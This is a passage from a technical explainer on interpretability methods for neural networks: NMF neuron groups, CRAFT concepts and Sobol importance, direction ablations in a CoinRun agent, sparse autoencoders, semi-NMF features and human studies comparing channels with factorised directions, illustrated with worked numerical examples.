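Olah and his co-authors use six groups by default. To draw a group's picture, they treat its channel pattern as a direction and optimise an image to activate it. For its heatmap, they lay the position weights over the photograph. Its score for a class is gradient times activation, applied to the group's share of every neuron's activation:

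A_g = Σ_p Σ_c S_pg · C_gc · ∂ℓ/∂a_pc.

For a photograph of a dog and a cat, they obtained these scores for six groups in mixed4d, ordered from left to right across the photograph:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.7 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Tiger cat | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide most of the evidence for "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat". Group 4 raises both logits equally, so it does not help explain the choice. Group 3 lowers both logits, but it lowers the cat's more, so it favours the dog.

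### A worked example

Take a made-up layer with four positions and three channels. NMF with two groups can reproduce its activations exactly.

| Position | Ear | Fur | Grass | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Puppy's neck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitten's back | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitten's paws | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Group 1 has the channel pattern (2, 1, 0), which is ear with some fur, and group 2 has (0, 1, 3), which is grass with some fur. Multiplying group 1's pattern by its weight of 2 at the puppy's head gives (4, 2, 0), the first row of the table.

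Suppose that the gradients of the Labrador logit are 0.5 for ear, 0.2 for fur and −0.1 for grass, at every position. The weights in each group add up to 3, so the scores are

Group 1: 3 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) = 3.6
Group 2: 3 × (1 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1) = −0.3.

The same layer's channel scores are 3 for ear, 1.2 for fur and −0.9 for grass. Both the channel scores and the group scores add up to 3.3, but the groups split the fur channel's 1.2 into 0.6 for the puppy's fur and 0.6 for the kitten's. The groups show that the puppy's ears and fur supported the label together, and where they did so.

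Like channel scores, group scores can hide effects that cancel. For example, Group 2's score of −0.3 is the sum of 0.6 from fur and −0.9 from grass.

### Why rule out negative numbers?

If negative numbers were allowed, two other patterns would reproduce the table just as well: (2, 2, 3) with weights 1, ½, ½ and 1, and (2, 0, −3) with weights 1, ½, −½ and −1. The first pattern contains all three channels at every position. The second adds to the ear channel and cancels the grass channel over the puppy, and does the reverse over the kitten. Neither pattern corresponds to anything in the photograph, and their scores, 3.3 and 0, do not show that the ears and the grass had opposite effects.

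In NMF, no pattern can cancel part of another. If a group's pattern includes grass, the group adds grass wherever its weight is above zero, so an accurate fit must keep that weight near zero where there is no grass. This favours patterns that correspond to separate parts. In Gillis's example, NMF breaks 2,429 photographs of faces down into eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. Many entries also end up at exactly zero, because the error would fall further only if they went negative, and these zeros make the patterns shorter to describe.

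Olah and his co-authors wrote that NMF's groups seemed more independent and meaningful than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, but they reported no measurements. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues later tested the idea on 157 people in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). Each participant saw a photograph with one area highlighted and chose which of five patterns it matched, each illustrated with sample images, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

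| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard factorisation that allows negative numbers. Clustering assigns each position to a single pattern. NMF clearly outperformed PCA in all three tests, but its advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. On the two ImageNet networks, participants were about as confident with PCA's patterns as with NMF's, so people's sense that a pattern is clear is a poor guide to whether they have understood it. Zhang and colleagues computed their patterns from many photographs of one class, near the end of the network, so their results are only indirect evidence about groups computed from a single photograph in mixed4d.

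Because of this constraint, NMF can never fit the table better than an unconstrained factorisation with the same number of patterns. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) describes NMF's higher error as part of the trade-off for readable parts. The difference can be small. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA, where 0 would be a perfect fit, so both methods left out a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also found that PCA preserved the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind, though the gap widened as they added patterns.

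### Activations, gradients or attributions?

The program can factorise any table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes three such tables, each suited to a different question.

| Table | Entry for each neuron | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | a | What did the network detect? |
| Gradients | ∂ℓ/∂a | What would change the output? |
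| Attributions | a · ∂ℓ/∂a | What caused the present output? |

For example, a channel that detects pointed ears may be inactive throughout a photograph of a puppy. Its activations and attributions are then zero, so it cannot appear in groups made from either. But its gradient for "Labrador retriever" may be strongly negative, meaning that adding pointed ears would lower the score. Groups made from gradients would therefore include it.

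To explain why the network chose "Labrador retriever", it is natural to factorise attributions rather than activations. Factorising activations gives priority to whatever is most active, even if it barely affects the label. This can be a serious problem with too few groups. If we ask for one group instead of two in the made-up layer, the best fit is roughly one part ear, three parts fur and eight parts grass. This group accounts for 68 percent of the squared activations but scores only 0.45 of the layer's 3.3, because it mostly leaves out the ears.

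Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, make the same objection to methods that use activations alone, which may pick out directions that the model ignores. Instead of NMF, they search for sets of directions, U, that make the average of

(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

as large as possible. Here a is the list of activations and c describes how the output responds to each of them, which for gradient times activation is simply the gradient. A direction contributes to this product only if it is active and also affects the output. For the label "basketball", one version of their method separated the evidence into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

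The published diagrams of neuron groups nevertheless factorise activations. Olah and his co-authors do not say why, but the reason is probably practical. ReLU activations are never negative, so standard NMF software can factorise them directly, whereas attributions can have either sign. In the made-up layer, for example, the grass attributions at the kitten's back and paws are −0.3 and −0.6. Activations also do not depend on the choice of attribution method. If the attributions came from gradient times activation, factorising them would leave out any interchangeable detectors that the method scores at zero.

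In the 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton, Olah and colleagues handled attributions of both signs by putting the positive ones in one set of rows and the sizes of the negative ones in another, then applying NMF to the combined table. For the made-up layer, one exact factorisation makes the cancellation inside the old group 2 visible by giving three groups: the puppy's ears and fur with a score of 3.6, the kitten's fur with 0.6, and the grass with −0.9.

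Their network played CoinRun, a video game, and they computed the attributions for its estimate of the chance of success. Using a few thousand frames of the game, they found that factorising attributions usually picked out more relevant objects than factorising activations when they asked for only a few groups. They judged this by eye. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel.

They also tested what the groups do by editing the network to ignore the direction for buzzsaws, an obstacle in the game. The edited network lost to buzzsaws in 12.8 percent of levels, up from 0.4 percent, while its other failures hardly changed. The group had therefore been identified correctly. It was not the network's only way of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited network lost to them in 32 percent of levels when they were invisible.

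The 2018 article reports no comparable test of its neuron groups. The meanings of individual channels had been checked, but no group was removed to see whether the label changed, and the article neither measures how much the groups left out nor compares the three kinds of table.

### Making groups in successive layers fit together

Factorising each layer separately may produce groups in one layer that have little to do with those in the next. For example, an ear group might feed partly into a dog group and partly into a cat group. The evidence is easier to follow through the network when the earlier layer's groups combine neatly into the later layer's groups. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls such groups "compatible" and describes a way to compute them.

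1. Factorise the later layer into N groups.
2. For every neuron in the earlier layer, compute its attribution to each of the N groups.
3. Split the neuron's activation into N parts, in proportion to the sizes of these attributions, ignoring their signs. The table now has N columns for each channel.
4. Apply NMF to the wider table.
5. In each resulting pattern, add the N entries for each channel back together.

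Suppose that the fur channel has an activation of 2 on both the puppy and the kitten, and that the later layer has a dog group and a cat group. In the ordinary table, the fur column contains 2 in both rows, and nothing in that column separates the two animals. If 90 percent of the puppy's fur attribution goes to the dog group and 90 percent of the kitten's goes to the cat group, the wider table has two fur columns:

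| Position | Fur, for the dog group | Fur, for the cat group |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Kitten | 0.2 | 1.8 |

NMF can now put the two patches of fur into different groups. The N parts add up to the original activation, so the last step still approximates the ordinary table.

One weakness is that ignoring signs treats a neuron that suppresses the cat group the same as one that supports it. Olah and his co-authors were not confident that this was the best definition of compatibility, and thought later work might replace it.

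### How many groups?

The researcher has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, unrelated things end up together or disappear, as the ears did in the made-up layer, while too many leave the reader with an unmanageable list again. Gillis calls the choice "rather tricky" and lists the usual approaches: trying several numbers, asking an expert, or checking how quickly the error of an unconstrained factorisation falls as patterns are added.

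Changing the number of groups can also alter every group. PCA keeps its existing patterns when it adds another, but Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF refits them all. Going from six groups to seven may therefore do more than split one group in two. If an explanation depends on a particular group, it is worth checking that a similar group appears with five or seven.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) computed groups from all the photographs of a class and varied the number of groups from 5 to 50. The groups accounted for the network's predictions much better as their number rose to 25, but improved little beyond that. A single photograph contains less variety and may need fewer groups.

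### Several answers for the same table

Even with a fixed number of groups, the answer may not be unique. Consider a layer with two positions and two channels whose activations are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with gradients of 0.5 and −0.1. Two pairs of groups reproduce it exactly:

| Channel patterns | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.0 and −0.4 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1.4 and 0.2 |

According to the first pair, one group supported the label and the other opposed it, but according to the second, both supported it. The activations give no reason to prefer either account.

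Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain when a factorisation has only one solution. Without constraints it never does, because one can always mix the patterns and adjust the weights to compensate. Ruling out negative numbers excludes many of these mixtures, and under some conditions leaves only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the groups. The ear and grass example has only one exact solution with two groups because each pattern has a channel that the other lacks, and each appears alone at some position. Real activations rarely separate so cleanly. Gillis notes that researchers often resolve the ambiguity by adding a preference, such as for patterns with many zeros, but the explanation then depends on that preference too.

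The program may also miss the best fit. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that finding it is computationally hard in general, even with only two groups. Standard programs are guaranteed at most to reach a fit that small changes can't improve, so different starting values can lead to different groups. In practice, NMF is steadier than this might suggest. When Fel and colleagues extracted patterns from different subsets of the same photographs, NMF's patterns varied much less than PCA's. They did not test different starting values on a single photograph, but a researcher can easily do so.

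### What the groups leave out

The groups rarely reproduce a real layer's activations exactly, and the leftover activations have their own attribution. Even a small leftover can have a large effect on the output. In the made-up layer, an error of 1 in an ear activation changes the logit by 0.5, while the same error in a grass activation changes it by only 0.1. NMF on activations gives both errors the same weight.

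Bhusal and colleagues tested how much this matters in a ResNet-34. They selected photographs that the network classified correctly, replaced the activations with versions rebuilt from the groups, and ran the rest of the network. With groups from CRAFT, an NMF method that works on a whole class, only 40 percent of the photographs of trains kept the right label. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' method rebuilt the activations more accurately than CRAFT did, but changed the class probabilities more.

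FACE, the method that Bhusal and colleagues propose, therefore minimises

½ · ‖A − S·C‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

where p and q are the class probabilities before and after the replacement, KL measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much this difference counts. With FACE, all the photographs in this test kept their labels. The researchers did not check whether people find the resulting groups as easy to understand.

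A simpler precaution is to show the leftover as an extra item with its own score, as *Understanding RL Vision* does. The leftover was often large when something unusual happened in the game and the network's output became extreme, which is when someone is most likely to want an explanation.

### New groups for every photograph

When researchers compute new groups for each image, a handful of groups can describe that image closely. But group 1 in one photograph has no particular relation to group 1 in the next. The ears may have their own group in one photograph and share a group with the snout in another. Researchers therefore cannot simply count how often the network relies on its "ear group", or assume that what they learned about a group from one puppy will hold for the next. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) can also factorise a set of images together, and Fel,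 Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, compute groups they can reuse on new photographs.

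## Can one set of groups explain decisions on many inputs?

Counting how often a network relies on floppy ears when it labels photographs "Labrador retriever" requires groups that stay the same across photographs. The usual solution is to factorise the activations from many photographs together and then keep the channel patterns fixed. Each pattern is a direction in the layer, so for a new photograph one only has to compute the strength of each direction. Researchers often call these shared directions *concepts*.

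### Concepts chosen by people or by clustering

An early method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018), relied on people to choose the concepts. To find a direction for stripes, one collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. TCAV measures the effect of stripes on a class using v · ∂ℓ/∂a, the rate at which the class's logit ℓ changes as the activations a move along v. The method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and has pictures for.

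ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction, 2019) finds concepts without labelled pictures. It cuts the photographs of a class into segments, enlarges each segment to the network's input size and clusters the resulting activations, taking the centre of each cluster as a concept. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that each segment can belong to only one cluster, although it may show both fur and grass. ACE also fills the area around each segment with a constant value, which may affect the activations.

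### How CRAFT builds its list

CRAFT replaces the clusters with NMF, so that several concepts can be present in the same place. It starts from photographs that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the people who labelled the data. It then takes rectangular crops and enlarges them, which avoids the filling. Many modern networks were also trained on similar crops.

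For each crop, CRAFT averages every channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. The table A therefore has a row for each crop and a column for each channel, and NMF approximates it as

A ≈ U · Wᵀ,

where W contains the channel patterns and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in their experiments. They illustrated each one with the crops that had the largest coefficients and sometimes with an optimised picture as well.

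For a new photograph with activations a, CRAFT keeps W and looks for the coefficients u that minimise

½ · ‖a − u · Wᵀ‖², with no negative entries in u.

This is *non-negative least squares*, the easy half of NMF, in which one of the two factors is already known.

A made-up list has two concepts over four channels, which detect ears, fur, grass and collars. The concepts' patterns are (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0). A new photograph of a puppy with a collar has activations (4, 2, 0, 5). The best coefficients are 2 and 0, which reproduce the ear and fur activations exactly but leave out the collar. Factorising this photograph on its own could have given the collar its own group.

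The concepts CRAFT finds depend on what the network has learned. When Fel and colleagues ran it on a network with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" were mostly mixtures of colours.

### Dividing an unclear concept

A network's activations for different photographs of the same class become more alike near the output. This makes the classes easy to separate, but it can also merge things that earlier layers represented separately, so a concept from a late layer may be a confusing mixture.

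When a concept is unclear, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops with the highest coefficients for it and applies NMF again, this time to those crops' activations at an earlier layer. This produces sub-concepts, which people in the paper's tests generally preferred to the original concept as a description of a crop. The researcher can repeat this as often as needed and so doesn't have to choose one layer in advance, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unclear.

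### How much does a concept matter?

A concept can describe the activations well without affecting the label, so CRAFT measures importance separately. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, called masks, and runs the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations. If Y is the resulting output, M_i is the mask for concept i and M_∼i stands for all the other masks, the *total Sobol index* is

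S_i = E_{M∼i}[ Var_{M_i}(Y | M_∼i) ] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of the output when concept i varies between absent and full strength and the other masks stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those masks. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the masks vary together. An index of 0 means that changing the concept made no difference to the output in any of the settings.

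The Sobol index can give credit to two units that can replace each other when a gradient gives them none. For min(1, x + y) at x = y = 1, gradient times activation and removing one unit at a time both gave scores of zero. The Sobol index is 0.6 for each unit, because x matters whenever the mask has weakened y. For xy, where both units are needed, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the index barely distinguishes units that can replace each other from units that are both needed. In both cases the two indices add up to more than 1, because each includes the interaction between the units.

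The index also has no sign and uses squared effects. In the made-up layer with a puppy and a kitten, the two neuron groups scored 3.6 and −0.3 for "Labrador retriever", and their Sobol indices are 0.993 and 0.007. A reader who saw only the indices would not know that the second group opposed the label, and might think it hardly mattered.

Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking of concepts with the ranking by TCAV scores. In the *deletion* test, they removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the logit fell. In the *insertion* test, they added concepts in the same order, starting from none, and measured how quickly it rose. Over 100,000 ImageNet photographs and five runs, the logit changed faster in both tests with the Sobol ranking. The same was true when they found the concepts by PCA and two other factorisations instead of NMF.

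This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank the concepts on a given list better than TCAV does. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices, because they are computed by masking concepts to varying degrees, and removing a concept is the extreme case of masking. The test also uses activations rebuilt from the listed concepts, so it cannot show whether the list omits something important. This limitation is serious because, in Bhusal and colleagues' test, replacing the original activations with CRAFT's reconstruction often changed the predicted label.

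### Finding a concept in a photograph or a sentence

Averaging over positions loses the location of each concept, so CRAFT has to recover it. The gradient of a concept's coefficient with respect to every pixel would help locate the concept, but the coefficient comes from a fitting procedure with many steps rather than a simple formula. Fel and colleagues apply implicit differentiation, which uses the conditions that the best fit must satisfy to calculate how the coefficients shift when the activations change slightly. An ordinary backward pass then continues from the activations to the pixels, and methods such as Grad-CAM can draw a separate heatmap for each concept.

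*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to classifiers of text such as film reviews, using sentences or whole reviews in place of crops. It locates a concept more simply, by deleting a word and measuring how much the concept's coefficient falls. This requires many runs of the model but avoids tracing gradients back through its attention layers. Deleting words shows only which words made the concept present. A separate Sobol index measures how much the concept mattered to the classification.

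### What a shared list makes possible

If the list of concepts is fixed, one can count how often each concept matters most. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues scored the concepts for each photograph of a class and recorded the most important one. For lemons, it was the texture of the peel in 90 percent of the photographs. When it was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right on only 40 percent of the photographs. The peel also helped to explain why the network had labelled an orange a lemon.

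An average for the class may not fit a single decision, as with the damage from removing a channel. Peel texture did not come first for one photograph in ten, and the photograph in question may be one of those.

The same approach can explain outputs other than labels. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) made one list from inputs on which a classifier was uncertain and another from inputs on which it was confident. When a network labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a breed of white dog, the important concepts for the label were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those for the network's uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs.

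Because a coefficient means roughly the same thing in every photograph, Roberts and colleagues could also use the concepts to sort photographs. They added blur or noise to some images and mixed in others from unfamiliar classes. A small trained classifier picked out the noise concepts, which a person would normally do by looking through the list. Ranking images by the coefficients of these concepts separated the useless images from the informative ones with an average score of 88 out of 100, while ranking by the classifier's overall uncertainty scored 80.

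### Explaining an agent's choices in a video game

*Understanding RL Vision* used the same few groups to explain a whole sequence of decisions in the game CoinRun. The player has to reach a coin without touching buzzsaws or enemies, and the network chooses each action from a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels. The groups come from attributions computed with integrated gradients in the third of five convolutional layers. Because the groups stay the same from frame to frame, a viewer can follow the evidence from buzzsaws or coins through an entire game.

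The trained network failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view for a moment, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared the player could no longer avoid it. The network has no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account. The diagrams also revealed two brief errors of recognition:

- The estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for one frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin direction.
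- It fell from 94 to 85 percent for one frame because the player's own figure, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw direction.

The authors picked these examples by hand, so they do not show how often such explanations are right. The edits to the network are a stronger check. To blind it to a direction v, Hilton and his co-authors multiplied the next layer's weights by

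P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. Besides the buzzsaw direction, the team removed the one for enemies moving left. This raised the share of levels lost to such enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Since the team tested each edit on 10,000 levels, the results confirm what the directions do in general. They do not confirm the attribution for any particular frame.

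Even a direction that passes this test can mean different things in different places. The game displays the player's speed as a shade of grey in the top left corner, and the coin direction also responds strongly to a white square there. The reader therefore needs to know where a direction was active before naming it.

More varied training data also seems to make directions easier to interpret. Two researchers examined directions in networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged that 20 percent made sense with 100 training levels and 84 percent with 100,000. Networks trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of unfamiliar levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed 99 percent. However, the researchers could sometimes guess which network they were looking at, and the article calls the link between variety and interpretable directions "highly unproven".

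### Sparse autoencoders

A class of photographs may need 25 concepts, but a language model deals with far more subjects. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) uses a much longer list of concepts, usually with more entries than the layer has neurons. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat it as another way to approximate a table of activations using a list of patterns and a table of coefficients. The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on the coefficients. The results table covers the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, where they did not measure an SAE.

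| Method | Coefficients for each input | Relative error | Coefficients equal to zero | Change between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Exactly one is active | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | None is negative | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| PCA | Any numbers | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| SAE | Only a few are active, and a trained network computes them | – | – | – |

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations a into a long list of coefficients z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation â. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write them as

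z = σ(W_enc · (a − b) + c)
â = W_dec · z + b,

where b and c are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to make

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ_i |z_i|

small over a large collection of inputs. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Another design, called TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients.

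An SAE has more directions than the layer has neurons, so it could copy the activations perfectly if it could use all its features at once. Restricting it to a few at a time gives the features a chance of being meaningful. If superposition is right, and the layer stores many features that are rarely present together, representing each activation with a few features from a long list may be close to how the layer stores information.

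For a single decision, one can then apply gradient times activation to each active feature. If d_i is the direction of feature i, its score is

A_i = z_i · (d_i · ∂ℓ/∂a).

Features with a coefficient of zero get a score of zero, so the reader only has to consider the active ones. The difference a − â also gets a score, (a − â) · ∂ℓ/∂a, which is the part of the attribution that the features don't account for.

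### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same features?

If an SAE recovered the features that a model uses, training it twice should give much the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

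In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the SAEs had about 33,000 features and shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, they had about 131,000 and shared 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Two researchers could therefore train SAEs in the same way and give different but readable explanations of the same output.

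The instability depends on the SAE's design and training. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on active features shared more features than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of this kind had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while longer lists of features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of a model's features.

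### Splitting, absorption and error

The length of the list also changes what the features mean. One feature in a small SAE may correspond to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, an effect called *feature splitting*. A feature for floppy ears might be replaced by separate features for long ears, short ears and ears against grass. Credit for a decision is then divided among more features, each with a smaller score, although the network has not changed.

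In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for that word is active instead. The penalty encourages this because it is smaller when one feature is active than when two are. Anyone who used the L feature to count how often a model relied on the first letter would miss "lion".

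*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reproduce the activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. This limit applies to NMF, and it is one reason to collect activations from a wide range of inputs. For example, ears and snouts may always appear together in photographs of Labradors, but not in photographs of rabbits and pigs.

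An SAE also never copies the activations exactly, and a good copy does not guarantee readable features. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs of three designs on three image networks and three sets of photographs. The SAEs reproduced between 89 and 99 percent of the variance in the activations. To test whether the features were readable, the researchers had a language model describe what each one responds to and then predict its activations on other images from that description. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The language model worked from written captions of the image patches, so poor captions may explain some of the low scores. The simplest design was also barely sparse, with about half of its features active at once.

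### Building features from neurons that fire together

SAE directions are learned from scratch and need not correspond to any particular neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, return to matrix factorisation and build features for language models out of MLP neurons. Ordinary NMF won't do, because MLP neurons in these models can have negative activations. They use *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation* (SNMF), which approximates the activations as

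A ≈ Z · Y.

Here A has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons whose weights may be negative. Y contains the strength of each feature at each token, and these strengths cannot be negative. Features can therefore only be added together, as in NMF, but a feature can include neurons whose activations fall below zero. During fitting, the program sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero, so each feature consists of a limited group of neurons. Y also shows directly which pieces of text gave rise to a feature.

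Shafran and colleagues made lists of 100 to 400 features for layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They tested first whether a feature detects what it seems to detect. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and the team generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score was

log(average similarity to the fitting sentences / average similarity to the neutral sentences),

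where the similarity is the highest cosine between the feature and the activations at any token. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. They did about as well as published SAEs with much longer lists, and better than SAEs that the team trained on the same data with the same number of features.

The second test was *steering*, in which researchers amplify a feature and check whether the model's text changes accordingly. The model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers strengthened or reversed a feature by various amounts, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. SNMF features did better than SAE features in all the layers tested, and often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a method that is given the concept in advance and subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about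 the concept.

The comparison with published SAEs is not entirely even, because it sets a complete list of 100 features against 100 drawn at random from a far longer list. Comparing with SAEs of equal size removes that difference, though people rarely train SAEs that small. Steering shows what a feature can do when someone amplifies it, but attribution requires measuring how much the feature did at its ordinary strength, and neither test measured this.

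A further experiment found that the features for the seven days of the week in GPT-2 Large shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Crediting the word "Monday" to a single core neuron would therefore be misleading, because that neuron supports "Tuesday" just as much.

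Factorising the features again with a shorter list merged specific days into broader features, such as the weekend, which is the reverse of feature splitting. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons into increasingly specific features, and not just a fault of SAEs. If so, there is no single correct list length, and the choice depends on how specific the explanation needs to be.

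### What a single decision loses

The wider the range of inputs a list covers, the less it adapts to any one of them.

| Method | Inputs covered by one list | Patterns in the list | Where a single decision may fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron groups | One photograph | About 6 | Effects too small to get a group |
| CRAFT | One class | 25 | Things that are unusual for the class |
| *Understanding RL Vision* | One game | 4 to 16 | Rare events |
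| SNMF | A collection of texts | 100 to 400 | Subjects too specific for a short list |
| SAE | A very large collection of inputs | Tens of thousands or more | Features that split, or that another SAE would not find |

A factorisation captures rare events poorly because it gives every input the same weight. *Understanding RL Vision* suggests this is why so much of the attribution was left over in unusual frames. A few such frames among thousands hardly affect the total error, so the factorisation is unlikely to use a direction for them.

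In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". According to Fel and colleagues, the two most influential concepts were dirt and the ski trousers that people often wear to clear snow. This explanation is plausible and far more informative than a heatmap over the astronaut's legs. But the concepts came from photographs that the network labels "shovel", so they probably didn't include a spacesuit. If so, the explanation could only represent the suit as the nearest available concept or leave it out. To check the explanation, one could factorise this photograph on its own and see whether a similar direction appears, then remove that direction and see whether the label changes.

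## Which units do people understand, and do they help people predict decisions?

CRAFT explained the label "shovel" with two concepts, dirt and ski trousers. Someone could recognise both in any photograph and still not know which other photographs the network will label "shovel". Researchers therefore use different experiments to test whether people recognise what a unit responds to and whether they can predict the network's output, though most have tested only recognition.

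### Channels against factorised directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues compared channels, which they call neurons, with NMF directions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. By the March 2026 version, they had recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses.

They adapted Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task. In each trial, people saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs as examples, then chose between two new ones. Each person did 40 trials, each on a different unit, and the units were either all channels or all directions.

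The team chose 80 channels in each network, spread over many layers, and found a partner direction for each one. They took the 300 photographs that activated the channel most, used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations on them into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a channel responds to cats, foxes and cars, its partner might respond only to cats. The directions affected the output about as much as the channels did in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG-16, as measured by gradient times activation.

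| Network and task | Channels | NMF directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched contrast photographs | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched contrast photographs | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues drew the weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from a broader category when they could not find enough. They did this to keep participants from choosing by the kind of object shown. Suppose a unit detects fish scales, and the photographs that activate it most all show fish. If the photographs that activate it least showed dogs, a participant could pick a new fish over a new dog without noticing the scales.

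With this control, the gap between channels and directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9. Different people took part in the two experiments, but the result suggests that the shortcut had made the gap look smaller than it was. After reviewing the trials by hand, the researchers judged that the control had only partly worked.

People also recognised directions more accurately in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16, while their accuracy on channels showed no reliable trend. The advantage of directions over channels is therefore largest in the late layers, where attribution scores also tend to be steadier.

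Colin and colleagues fitted the directions to the photographs that most activated a single channel. This made the pairing fair, but in practice researchers factorise a whole class or a whole layer, and the team did not test whether directions found that way are equally clear.

### Which network is easier to understand depends on the unit

The same study measured how closely each direction follows a single channel. For a direction d in a layer with p channels, the *axis-alignment* score is

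H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

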